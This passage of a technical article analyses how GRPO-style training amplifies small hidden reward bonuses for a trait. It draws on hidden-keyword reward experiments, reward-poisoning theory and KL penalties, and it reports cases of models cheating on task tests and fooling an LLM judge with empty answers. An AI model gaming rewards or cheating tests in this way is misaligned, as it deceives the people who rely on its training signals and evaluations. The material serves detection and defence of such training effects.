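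If the coefficient cancels, reducing it should not help. Wang registered this prediction in advance and tested three values:

| Coefficient | Size of the amplified advantages | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

All three runs collapsed. Changing the group size to 8 or 16 did not prevent it either. In total, eleven runs kept this reward in place with the ordinary division and no other safeguard, and all eleven collapsed. (In a separate synthetic environment, where the models could barely solve anything to begin with, training stalled instead.)

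Wang then removed only the division by the standard deviation and kept the auxiliary reward at 0.1. Success ended at 51.6%, close to the 52.6% reached by a run with neither the division nor the auxiliary reward. In a longer evaluation of 140 games, these two models succeeded 52.9% and 57.9% of the time, respectively, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, while the collapsed model succeeded 0.7% of the time. The collapsed and recovered runs differed only in the division, so the division was a necessary part of the cause.

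Wang also prevented collapse by discarding the all-fail groups while keeping the division, and the final success rate was 39.6%. Replacing the prediction score with random numbers of similar spread reduced success to 23.4%, but the model did not become stuck at zero. Amplified noise was therefore harmful by itself, but complete collapse required a signal that the model could learn to raise. When Wang removed the division from a model that had already collapsed, the model did not recover in 50 further steps.

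Wang also devised a rule for detecting a collapse early, which raises an alarm once the randomness of the model's outputs has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and the average attempt has reached 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to fourteen others. It detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It also raised an alarm for one of the eleven runs that did not collapse, which scored somewhat below the baseline in a later evaluation. Declining randomness alone would have been a poor signal because it also occurred in runs that were doing well.

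### From all-fail groups to all-correct groups

The ALFWorld results come from groups in which every attempt failed, whereas a bonus for correct solutions matters most when every attempt passes. The calculation is the same in both cases because subtracting the mean removes the reward all rollouts share, whether it is 0 or 1. Differences in the prediction reward can also dominate when task scores within a group are close but not identical. This happened in WebShop, a simulated online store that gives graded scores instead of pass or fail, where the prediction reward lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0%. Removing the division restored it to 59.4%.

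The collapse should not happen here, because only correct programs can earn the bonus, so it never rewards a failure. Wang's auxiliary reward was available to failing agents, and pursuing it made them fail more. Here, the number of all-correct groups grows because the model is learning the task. The model should still solve its tasks and use the phrase more often.

The speed of the collapse is also a poor guide, because prediction scores differed in almost every group until late in training, whereas a phrase with a trait rate of 1% is missing from most groups of eight. Wang's software also calculated the standard deviation over every step of every attempt in a group, up to 200 values, which allows advantages of up to about 14, compared with 2.65 for eight rollouts with one reward each. Most of the individual runs used a single random seed, and all the comparisons used one family of models,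 so the exact success rates are less certain than the contrast between collapse and recovery.

The early-warning rule would probably miss a rewarded phrase, because two of its three conditions are that the agent predicts perfectly and that it runs out of time, and a model that adds a few words to a comment does neither.

### Other ways to compute the advantage

The main alternatives to GRPO's normalization affect the bonus in different ways. The table compares the advantage of a correct program with the phrase to that of a correct program without it. It assumes a bonus of 0.02 and a group of eight programs, one of which has the phrase.

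| Method | Gap when 4 of 8 pass | Gap when all 8 pass |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.04 | 3.02 |
| No division | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Division by the whole batch's standard deviation, 50% of the batch correct | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same, 99% of the batch correct | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separate normalization, bonus weighted at 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Separate normalization, equal weights | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| GRPO, keeping only groups with both right and wrong answers | 0.04 | Group discarded |
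| GRPO, keeping every group whose total rewards differ | 0.04 | 3.02 |

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The gap is then b in every group, so reducing the bonus reduces its effect in proportion. This change rescued Wang's agents, but the bonus still favors the phrase in every group where the phrase appears.

Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into parameter changes, may also undo part of the benefit of removing the division. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) points out that Adam is unaffected when all gradients shrink by the same factor. Without the division, the bonus stays small relative to the signal from right and wrong answers. But if the model almost never fails, that signal fades, and Adam will gradually scale up what is left, including the bonus.

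Some methods divide by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. Because the batch usually contains both passes and failures, the bonus stays small even in a group where every answer is correct. In Wang's experiments, REINFORCE++, which scales rewards this way, did not collapse with the prediction reward, although its success rate was lower with the reward (48.4%) than without it (55.2%). A method that formed its groups differently but still divided by the standard deviation within each group did collapse.

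The protection weakens as the whole batch becomes easier. With one failure among 512 rollouts, the gap would be just under 0.5. With no failures, the bonus would be the only source of variation in the batch's rewards, so b would cancel as it does in a single group, and the gap would be about 10 at a trait rate of 1%. Mixing hard and easy tasks in every batch prevents this.

**Normalizing each reward separately.** If the environment reports the bonus separately from the test result, a trainer can normalize both within the group and then add them with chosen weights. In every group, the effect of the bonus then depends on its weight and not its original size. With a weight of 0.02, the gap is 0.06. With equal weights, it is 3.02 even in mixed groups, which is worse than ordinary GRPO.

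Wang tried this method with the prediction reward's contribution limited to 0.1. The model did not collapse, but its success rates in the 140-game evaluation were 27.9% and 32.1% with two random seeds, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% without the prediction reward. The method also requires the trainer to know that there are two rewards, but an environment from an outside supplier may return only their sum.

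DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) samples more groups than it needs and discards those with nothing to compare. Chang and colleagues say it keeps a group only if the group contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer, while Bay and Yearick say it discards a group if the standard deviation of its rewards is zero. The two rules select the same groups when the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

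With a bonus, filtering on accuracy and filtering on total reward give different results. An all-correct group that contains the phrase has no variation in accuracy, so an accuracy filter discards it, along with the phrase's advantage of +2.65. But the group's total rewards have a standard deviation of 0.0066, so a filter that discards only groups with a standard deviation of exactly zero keeps it. That filter still discards all-correct groups without the phrase, and further sampling replaces them. Groups that reward the phrase therefore make up a larger share of the batch than they would with no filter.

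Suppose the phrase appears in 1% of programs and 99% of programs pass. Then about 7% of groups contain the phrase and have only passing programs. A filter that removes groups with no variation in total reward raises the share of such groups to about 48%. At a pass rate of 95%, the filter raises their share from about 5% to 13%. Hou's implementation of GRPO, for example, removes groups with no variation in reward. The code of a trainer that uses filtered sampling is worth checking to see which quantity the filter tests.

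Filtering by accuracy does not reduce task learning, but it leaves the gap of 0.04 to 0.06 in mixed groups, and a larger incentive can change the model's behavior through those groups alone. Chang and colleagues used this filter and still shortened their models' answers by more than half. Their length penalty was much larger than a bonus of 0.02, however, and DAPO also penalizes overlong answers.

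### Why accuracy does not reveal the effect

Experiments that compare these methods on ordinary tasks often find little difference. Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using four variants of GRPO's normalization with two random seeds each. The variants' average final accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 percentage points. Dr. GRPO beat the standard method with both seeds, but by no more than 1.8 points. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, also found that the division had little effect in mathematics with 0/1 rewards.

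The result was different with a reward model that gives each answer a continuous score. Removing the division raised their model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing benchmark. They argue that when the answers to a prompt have nearly equal scores, most of the difference between them is noise, and the division scales it up to the size of a large difference. The division enlarges a small bonus in the same way, but the bonus favors the same trait each time, so it does not average out as noise does.

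The methods treat a bonus differently mainly in groups where every answer is correct. Those groups contribute nothing when rewards are 0 or 1, as in the mathematics experiments, so those experiments provide little evidence about the risk from a bonus.

The bonus would probably leave accuracy about the same. In an all-correct group, the update raises the probability of one correct program and lowers that of the other seven. If programs with and without the phrase pass equally often, this shift leaves the pass rate unchanged. Accuracy may still fall slightly because training makes seven correct programs less likely, but the drop could easily be smaller than the variation between seeds.

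As a control, Gwak and Ritter replaced their auxiliary score with random numbers, which the division also amplifies in unanimous groups. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 26.0%, compared with 25.5% without an auxiliary score. Training covered only 30 problems, twice each, so a longer run might have shown a larger effect. Wang's random reward did reduce success substantially, but failing agents could receive it, and they often failed at the task.

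It is better to check the rewards within all-correct groups, which should be identical under a strict pass/fail grader. With 64 tasks per step, a pass rate of 90% and a trait rate of 1%, about 28 groups per step would be all-correct. On average, about two of those would contain the phrase and have rewards that differ by exactly 0.02. The trainer doesn't have to guess the trait in advance to use this check. It is less informative when the reward legitimately includes a judge's score, because the rewards of correct programs then differ in every group.

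## How fast a rewarded trait spreads during training

The advantages determine how strongly one update favors the phrase "nice and tidy". How fast the phrase spreads also depends on how often the model already writes it and how easily its probability changes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) combines these quantities into an equation for GRPO. The equation was written for good and bad solutions, but the derivation works for any two kinds of output, including programs with and without a trait.

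### The law of motion

Take a single task and suppose that one number, z, controls the trait rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This z is the log-odds of the trait, which is 0 when p is 50% and about −4.6 when p is 1%. Raising z raises the log-probability of an output with the trait at a rate of 1 − p, and lowers that of an output without it at a rate of p. The policy gradient multiplies each of these rates by the output's advantage and averages over outputs. If A1 and A0 are the average advantages with and without the trait, and η is the learning rate, then one update gives

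change in z = η · [p · A1 · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · A0 · p] = η · p(1 − p) · (A1 − A0)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

change in p = η · [p(1 − p)]² · (A1 − A0)

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, for different reasons. The first arises because the training signal for the trait comes only from comparing outputs that have it with outputs that don't, and such comparisons are scarce when nearly all outputs have the trait or nearly all lack it. The second arises because the curve that turns z into p is almost flat when p is near 0 or 1.

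Now suppose that every program passes, so that only the bonus separates them. Without division by the standard deviation, A1 − A0 is simply b, and

change in p = η · b · [p(1 − p)]²

With the division, b cancels, as the previous section showed. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is b · √(p(1 − p)), so the difference in advantage is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and

change in p = η · [p(1 − p)]^1.5

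This is the equation that Rad and colleagues give for learning from a perfect grader, with "has the trait" in place of "is correct".

A third version, the replicator equation, comes from evolutionary biology, where it describes how a type spreads through a population when it reproduces faster than average:

change in p = η · b · p(1 − p)

Rad and colleagues derive the equation for an update that maximizes the average advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the previous model. This update multiplies the probability of each output by e^(ηA), so the log-odds of the trait rise by the same amount, ηb, at every step. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) starts from an equation of this kind to model the training of reasoning models. Applying the covariance rule of Shapira and colleagues repeatedly in small steps also gives the equation.

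No real model follows any of the three laws exactly, because a language model has no single number for each trait, its tasks share parameters, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the updates. The laws are more useful for predicting the shape of the curve than the number of steps.

### Slow start, fast middle, saturation

Solving each equation gives how long the trait takes to reach 50% of outputs. Each column uses different units, so the numbers can only be compared within a column.

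| Starting rate | No division, in units of 1/(ηb) | GRPO, large all-correct groups, in units of 1/η | Replicator, in units of 1/(ηb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 108 | 19.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63.2 | 6.9 |

Under GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, a trait that starts out ten times rarer takes a little over three times as long to spread. Without that division, it takes almost ten times as long. Under the replicator equation, each tenfold reduction in the trait's starting frequency adds only a fixed delay.

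All three curves are S-shaped, and the trait spreads fastest when half of the outputs show it. Under the GRPO law, it spreads 127 times faster at 50% than at 1%. A trait that starts at 1% stays below 10% for the first 73% of the time it takes to reach 50%, so someone checking the outputs partway through a run could easily conclude that nothing is happening. Growth slows again as the trait approaches 100%, which it never quite reaches. The share of outputs without the trait shrinks roughly as 4/(η²t²) after t updates.

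### Direction and speed

Every factor in the law of motion except A1 − A0 is positive, so the sign of this difference determines whether the trait spreads toward all outputs or declines toward none. Its size affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues summarize this result as "rate, not fate". They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks while randomly flipping some of the grader's verdicts. Validation accuracy rose when the grader accepted right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and fell when it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate. In their mathematical model, halving the difference between the two acceptance rates doubles the time needed to reach a given accuracy.

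If rewards aren't divided by their group's standard deviation, halving the bonus b doubles the time a trait takes to spread but doesn't change how common it eventually becomes. Under GRPO, which does this division, halving b doesn't change the speed either in groups where every answer is correct.

Real training runs end, so a difference in speed can look like a difference in outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, the final score was 20.8 with a clean grader and 14.6 to 16.0 with a very noisy one. They also report that in keyword experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the damage tracked the keyword's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency, which matches the replicator equation for the initial growth of a rare trait. A keyword that earned its reward only half the time did not take over. The prediction about the final outcome also assumes that nothing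 opposes the spread, but a KL penalty can stop it earlier, as can a loss of task reward caused by the trait.

### Rare traits in small groups

The GRPO law assumes groups large enough to contain both kinds of output. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when groups are too small for that, for a model that learns whether to answer a question or abstain. When the probability p of the rarer choice is well above 1/G, where G is the group size, the push on its log-odds is proportional to √p. When p is well below 1/G, a group contains at most one example of that choice, whose advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1), and the push is only about p · √(G − 1).

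For groups of 8, the boundary is at 12.5%, so a trait at 1% is far below it. An exact calculation gives a push of 0.026 in all-correct groups, compared with 0.099 under the large-group law. The trait then takes about 44/η to reach 50%, instead of 19.7/η. Without the division, a bonus of 0.02 would take about 5,400/η at the same learning rate, which is still more than a hundred times as long. These figures assume that every group is all-correct, but at a pass rate of 90%, fewer than half of them are.

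*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives the chance that a trait appears at least once in a group as 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the trait's rate and G is the group size. At a rate of 1% and a group size of 8, this is the 7.7% from the opening example. If the rate is exactly zero, the chance is also zero, and the trait does not grow under any of the laws, whatever the bonus.

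Language models give almost any phrase some tiny probability, so in practice the length of the run limits which phrases can be reinforced. With 512 rollouts per step, a phrase that appears once in 10,000 outputs turns up about every 20 steps. One that appears once in a million has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 steps. Lochab and colleagues warn that an answer with a probability far below 1/G receives practically no reinforcement. But their analysis treats each task separately. A comment phrase can occur in any program, and reinforcing it on one task probably makes it more likely on others, so its spread depends on how often it appears in the whole batch.

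Chance has a large effect near this limit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could fool the language model that judged its mathematics answers. Five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Earlier training also matters. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), several models did not learn to cheat on a task's tests through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating. At first the models still almost never cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of them peaked at cheating rates of 80 to 90%. Cheating earned far more in this experiment than a bonus of 0.02, but a measured rate near zero did not prevent it from spreading.

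### Prime Intellect's hidden keywords

The closest experimental test of these growth curves is Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company, which hosts environments and training runs, rewarded a small model for using a secret word and measured how soon the word took over. The reward was

combined = (1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

The visible part of the reward scored the task described in the prompt. In most experiments, the task was to write a short text that met conditions a program could check, such as having exactly five sentences, no commas and the word "energy" at least twice. The hidden part was 1 if the response contained the secret word, usually "silver", and 0 otherwise. The prompt never mentioned the word or the reward for it. Each run trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001, which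 took about half an hour and cost $0.64.

The hidden reward did not depend on the visible one, so a response that failed every condition still earned w for using the word. The bonus considered here goes only to correct solutions.

Prime Intellect tested the effect of rarity by asking for a story about an ancient forest, with no further conditions, and rewarding a different word in each run. The table shows how often each word appeared before training and how many steps it took to reach half of the responses. The last four columns, which are not from Prime Intellect, apply the growth laws to the same starting rates, with each law's time scale set so that "midnight" takes 18 steps.

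| Word | Starting rate | Measured steps to 50% | No division | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 165 | 58 | 153 | 28 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 83 | 41 | 79 | 25 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 56 | 33 | 54 | 23 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – | – | – |

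"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising. All the words that started below 50% became more common, and those that started rarer took longer to spread, as all the laws predict. However, no law fits every word. The large-group GRPO law is accurate to within four steps for "copper" and "forgotten" but predicts much too fast a spread for "Tuesday". The two slower laws can account for the delay in "Tuesday" but predict around 80 steps for "copper". The replicator equation matches "forgotten" but is too fast for "ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday".

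Five words are too few to show which law is right, and the starting rates of the rarest ones are uncertain. All six rates are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once in 640 samples. If so, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The words also differ in how naturally they fit into a forest story, and timing depends on more than the starting rate. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when a model will begin to exploit its reward, found that a higher initial rate does not always lead to an earlier takeoff. With the same starting model, changing the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts or the learning rate could shift the timing considerably.

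Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below about 1%, where finding the first examples takes most of the time. It does look flat between "copper" and "ocean", but across the rest of the table it gets steeper as phrases become rarer. Halving the rate adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday". The company also concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment supports this down to about 0.16%, but does not test phrases that a model writes once in a million outputs.

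### Takeoff and its warning signs

When Prime Intellect used "silver" as the secret word, the share of responses containing it and the variance of the hidden reward within groups both stayed near zero at first. Both then rose over roughly 20 steps, with the share reaching about 50%. Once the share stayed above 50%, the variance fell back toward zero because nearly every response contained the word.

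In every run where the word "silver" took over, the variance peaked within two steps of the 50% mark, when 34% to 58% of responses contained it. This is because the variance of a yes/no trait with rate p is p(1 − p), which is greatest at one half. The peak therefore comes too late to serve as a warning. A trainer would do better to watch for the rise, since the variance reaches 36% of its maximum when the trait rate is only 10%.

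Rewarding one word can also change how often other words appear. When "Tuesday" earned the reward, the frequency of nine other words that the company tracked changed by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model had moved from atmospheric fairy tales to adventure stories, where a day of the week is less out of place. Rewarding "copper", which was about as rare as "Tuesday" at the start, caused almost no such shift, because a copper key or copper-colored leaves fit into any forest story. A trainer who does not know which trait is rewarded might therefore notice the changes in other words first.

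### The effect of task difficulty

Prime Intellect then kept the prompts and the secret word fixed and varied how the visible reward was calculated:

| Visible reward | How it behaved | Steps until half of the responses contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions met, or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one condition is enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
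| Average over all conditions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was either too hard for the model or already solved. Prime Intellect's explanation is that differences in the visible reward dominate the updates while the model can still improve at the task, and the hidden reward determines their direction once those differences disappear. GRPO's division would produce this pattern. Adam might also produce it without the division, because it scales up whatever signal remains, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

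Only half of the pattern should apply to a bonus for correct solutions, because the model never receives the bonus on tasks it always fails. Tasks it always solves remain a risk, consistent with the earlier calculation for all-correct groups. The table has one figure per condition and no spread between seeds, so small differences, such as 47 versus 51 steps, may be due to chance.

Two attempts to block the word made it spread sooner. In one, Prime Intellect added a condition that no word could contain the letter "v", which rules out "silver". The condition was so hard to satisfy that the visible reward stopped rising, and the model took up the forbidden word anyway. In the other, a system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colors. "Silver" then took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without a system prompt. In a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, it took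 off at step 53 instead of 66. The company suggests that mentioning metals raises the probability of "silver" more than "do not" lowers it. Telling the models that they could optimize for any scoring pattern had no consistent effect. "Silver" took off earlier in the smaller model, at step 51, but did not take off within 100 steps in the larger one.

### Traits that move without a bonus

A trait that becomes more common during training has not necessarily earned a bonus. Three other causes can move it.

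A trait can spread by chance. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that under a strict pass/fail reward, the relative probabilities of correct answers stay constant in the idealized equation, but the randomness of small batches makes them drift. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, and it can end with one variant replacing the others despite having no advantage. Lochab and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy model with three correct answers that started out equally likely. GRPO ended up with only one of them, and which one was arbitrary.

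Researchers disagree about whether the drift has a direction. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the most common correct strategy gains on the others even without sampling noise, but in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's it does not. The two models differ in the same way as the squared law and the replicator equation. The extra factor of p(1 − p) makes a likelier strategy respond more strongly to the same advantage. If this effect applied to comment phrases at all, it would make rare ones rarer.

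Under GRPO, a bonus for a phrase has a much larger effect than chance. Suppose each step samples 64 groups of 8 programs, 90% of programs pass and 1% contain the phrase. In the all-correct groups, the bonus gives programs with the phrase advantages that sum to about +5.7 per step. In the mixed groups, their advantages add a random sum of about 1.7 in either direction, depending on which programs happen to contain the phrase. If the phrase stayed at 1% for 100 steps, the bonus would contribute a total of about 570, and chance only about 17 in either direction, because the random sums partly cancel.

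The second cause is clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherits from PPO. Once an update has raised a token's probability by a set proportion, often 20%, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further on that batch. At that setting, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points before it reaches the limit, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this favors habits that are already common. The researchers trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards assigned by coin flip. Its accuracy on a benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The share of its solutions written as Python code, which it could not run, rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers disabled clipping, using three different methods, the habit did not spread in the same way over 650 steps. Models from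 other families mostly gained nothing from random rewards.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned it off, so they conclude that clipping cannot account for the gains in accuracy. They do agree that clipping concentrates the model's outputs, which became more varied without it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower accuracy under GRPO, depending on the seed, while accuracy stayed flat under two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely. In a minimal test with two equally good options, GRPO drifted toward the one that was more likely at the start. Clipping may therefore help explain why a habit grows from 65% to 95%, but it does not explain well why a phrase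 grows from 1%.

The third cause is a real difference in pass rates, and *Spurious Rewards* contains examples in both directions. With rewards for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first used Python much more often, because its solutions in code were more often right. It then used Python less as it got better at reasoning in words. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate in code than in words, and the same rewards made it use code less. None of these runs rewarded Python itself. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the word "python", after 20 steps more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers used code.

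### Separating the bonus from everything else

A second training run with the same starting model, tasks and settings but no bonus can tell these causes apart. If a correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the trainer can remove the bonus without the supplier's help by replacing every reward above 1 with exactly 1. If the phrase spreads equally in both runs, the bonus is not responsible. If it spreads only with the bonus, the trainer still needs to repeat both runs with several seeds to check whether chance explains the difference. Drift should make the phrase more common in some runs and less common in others, whereas a bonus should make it more common in nearly all of them.

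The control run without a bonus also has fewer sources of noise, because its all-correct groups contribute nothing to the update. A further control can give the same 0.02 to randomly chosen correct programs, whether or not they contain the phrase. All-correct groups then still produce large advantages, but they no longer favor any particular trait. Gwak and Ritter, and Wang in the Dark Room experiments, used random scores for a similar purpose, and the summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as a routine check. If the phrase takes over only when the 0.02 depends on it, neither noise nor clipping can be the main cause.

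## How large the bonus has to be

A bonus makes a trait spread if it outweighs whatever holds the trait back, so there is no fixed size below which a bonus is harmless. The trait may lead to fewer correct answers, for example, or a KL penalty may keep the model close to its earlier behavior. If nothing opposes the trait, even a tiny bonus is enough in a long training run.

### Traits that cost correct answers

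Let q1 and q0 again be the pass rates of programs with and without the trait, and suppose that q1 is lower. The trait still pays on average when

q1 · (1 + b) > q0, which means b > (q0 − q1) / q1

If the trait lowers the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.79, the bonus must exceed 0.01 / 0.79, or about 0.013. A bonus of 0.02 would outweigh the loss even if the pass rate fell to 0.785. On hard tasks, fewer programs receive the bonus, so it must be larger to offset the same loss of one percentage point. A drop from 0.10 to 0.09 requires a bonus of more than 0.11.

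A trait that doesn't reduce the rest of the reward, such as the phrase "nice and tidy" in a comment, has a threshold of zero. Silently ignoring errors might make some programs fail, which would raise the threshold.

This formula compares average rewards, which is the right comparison if training only subtracts the group's mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose one program in a group of eight has the trait, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance of passing. All seven pass in about 21% of groups. In those groups, the program with the trait gets an advantage of +2.65 if it passes, however small the bonus, and −2.65 if it fails. A very small bonus makes almost no difference in the other groups. Averaged over all groups, the trait has a positive advantage as long as programs with it pass more than about 63% of the time.

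GRPO could therefore begin to spread a trait that lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points and earns a bonus of 0.001. The trait would find it harder to spread later, because a lower pass rate makes all-correct groups rarer. Programs with the trait would have to pass about 71% of the time to displace the last programs without it. Larger groups also restore the protection, because at a pass rate of 80%, a group of 64 is almost never all-correct. The threshold then returns to about 0.013.

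### Thresholds from the theory of reward poisoning

Earlier research on reward poisoning, in which an attacker alters a learner's rewards, produced thresholds of the same kind. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that estimates the long-run value of each action, and an attacker who can change any single reward by at most Δ. Let γ be the weight the learner gives to a reward that arrives one step later. The learner ends up with the correct behavior despite the attack if

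Δ < (1 − γ) · (smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best) / 2

and the attacker can enforce a chosen behavior if

Δ > (1 + γ) · (largest gap the attacker has to overcome) / 2

When the task is a single choice between two actions, γ is 0 and both thresholds equal half the gap. Half is enough because the attacker can raise one reward and lower the other. An attacker who can only raise rewards needs the whole gap, which agrees with the calculation above, where a bonus of 0.013 on 79% of attempts adds 0.01 on average. Zhang and colleagues advise designers to leave large gaps between the best action and the rest. That advice does not help with an unchecked trait, because a verifier that ignores the trait leaves no gap.

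*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that some environments resist poisoning whatever the size of the gap. It studies learners whose rewards are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Changing the reward for one action then changes the rewards for others that share its features, and sometimes no permitted set of weights makes the attacker's target the best choice. Solving a small optimization problem shows whether an environment is resistant. In a resistant environment, an attacker must keep altering rewards for as long as training lasts. This kind of resistance is unlikely to protect a language model from a bonus for a phrase, because the model can easily distinguish outputs that contain the phrase from outputs that don't.

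Limiting the size of rewards can block some bonuses but not others. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who changes only rewards cannot guarantee success for every target behavior if rewards must stay within fixed bounds. Without bounds, the attacker can, and the total change needed grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. But capping rewards at 1 removes a bonus only if ordinary correct answers already earn 1. If a grader gives 0.98 to some correct programs and 1 to others, the second group still gets a bonus of 0.02 without exceeding the cap. Converting every reward to exactly 0 or 1 removes the bonus in both cases.

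In tasks with many steps, a fixed bonus can fail to make the agent learn the rewarded action, however large the bonus is. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea) proves this with small examples. In one, skipping the rewarded action leads to later bonuses that are worth more, so raising the bonus makes both options more attractive. In another, the agent takes a slower route because it can collect more bonuses along the way. Neither problem arises when the grader adds the bonus once, to a finished program.

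### How far a KL penalty lets the trait spread

With a KL penalty, the trait stops spreading when a further increase would cost more in penalty than it would earn in reward. In the ideal trade-off that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β). Correct programs with the phrase "nice and tidy" get the factor e^((1 + b)/β), and other correct programs get e^(1/β). If the phrase does not affect the pass rate, dividing one factor by the other leaves only the bonus:

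final odds = initial odds × e^(b/β)

The odds are p / (1 − p), so a phrase that appears in 1% of outputs has odds of 1 to 99. With β = 0.04, a bonus of 0.02 multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or 1.65, and the phrase ends up in 1.6% of outputs. With β = 0.01, it ends up in 6.9%. With β = 0.001, the factor is e^20, about 485 million, and nearly every output has the phrase.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule for any two outputs and uses it to find the β at which they become equally likely. In one simulation, one output had a reward of 1.0, and the other had a reward of 0.75 but was more likely at the start. The rule predicted that the preference would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

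Solving the rule for b gives the bonus that would bring a trait to half of all outputs:

b = β · ln[(1 − p0) / p0]

| Starting rate | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.088 | 0.022 | 0.0022 |
| 1% | 0.184 | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1% | 0.276 | 0.069 | 0.0069 |

Rarity does little to prevent amplification, because a trait that starts out a hundred times rarer needs only about three times the bonus. By contrast, the required bonus is proportional to β.

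GX-Chen and colleagues use such small differences deliberately. Their training method raises the rewards of good but unlikely answers just enough to make all good answers equally probable. At β = 0.001, an answer 99 times less likely than the most common one gets an increase of 0.0046, the same as in the table. The method made the outputs of language models more varied and improved their quality, which suggests that such adjustments can steer real models.

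At this end point, a lower pass rate matters much less than it did at the start, because the ideal model has almost stopped producing programs that fail, with or without the trait. The initial pass rates only multiply the final odds of the trait by q1/q0, so a bonus above β · ln(q0/q1) is enough to make the trait more common. If the trait lowers the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.79 and β = 0.04, the bonus has to exceed 0.0005, compared with 0.013 under the earlier formula. This assumes that the model can learn to write programs that have the trait and also pass. If the trait makes certain tasks impossible, programs with the trait cannot earn the bonus on those tasks.

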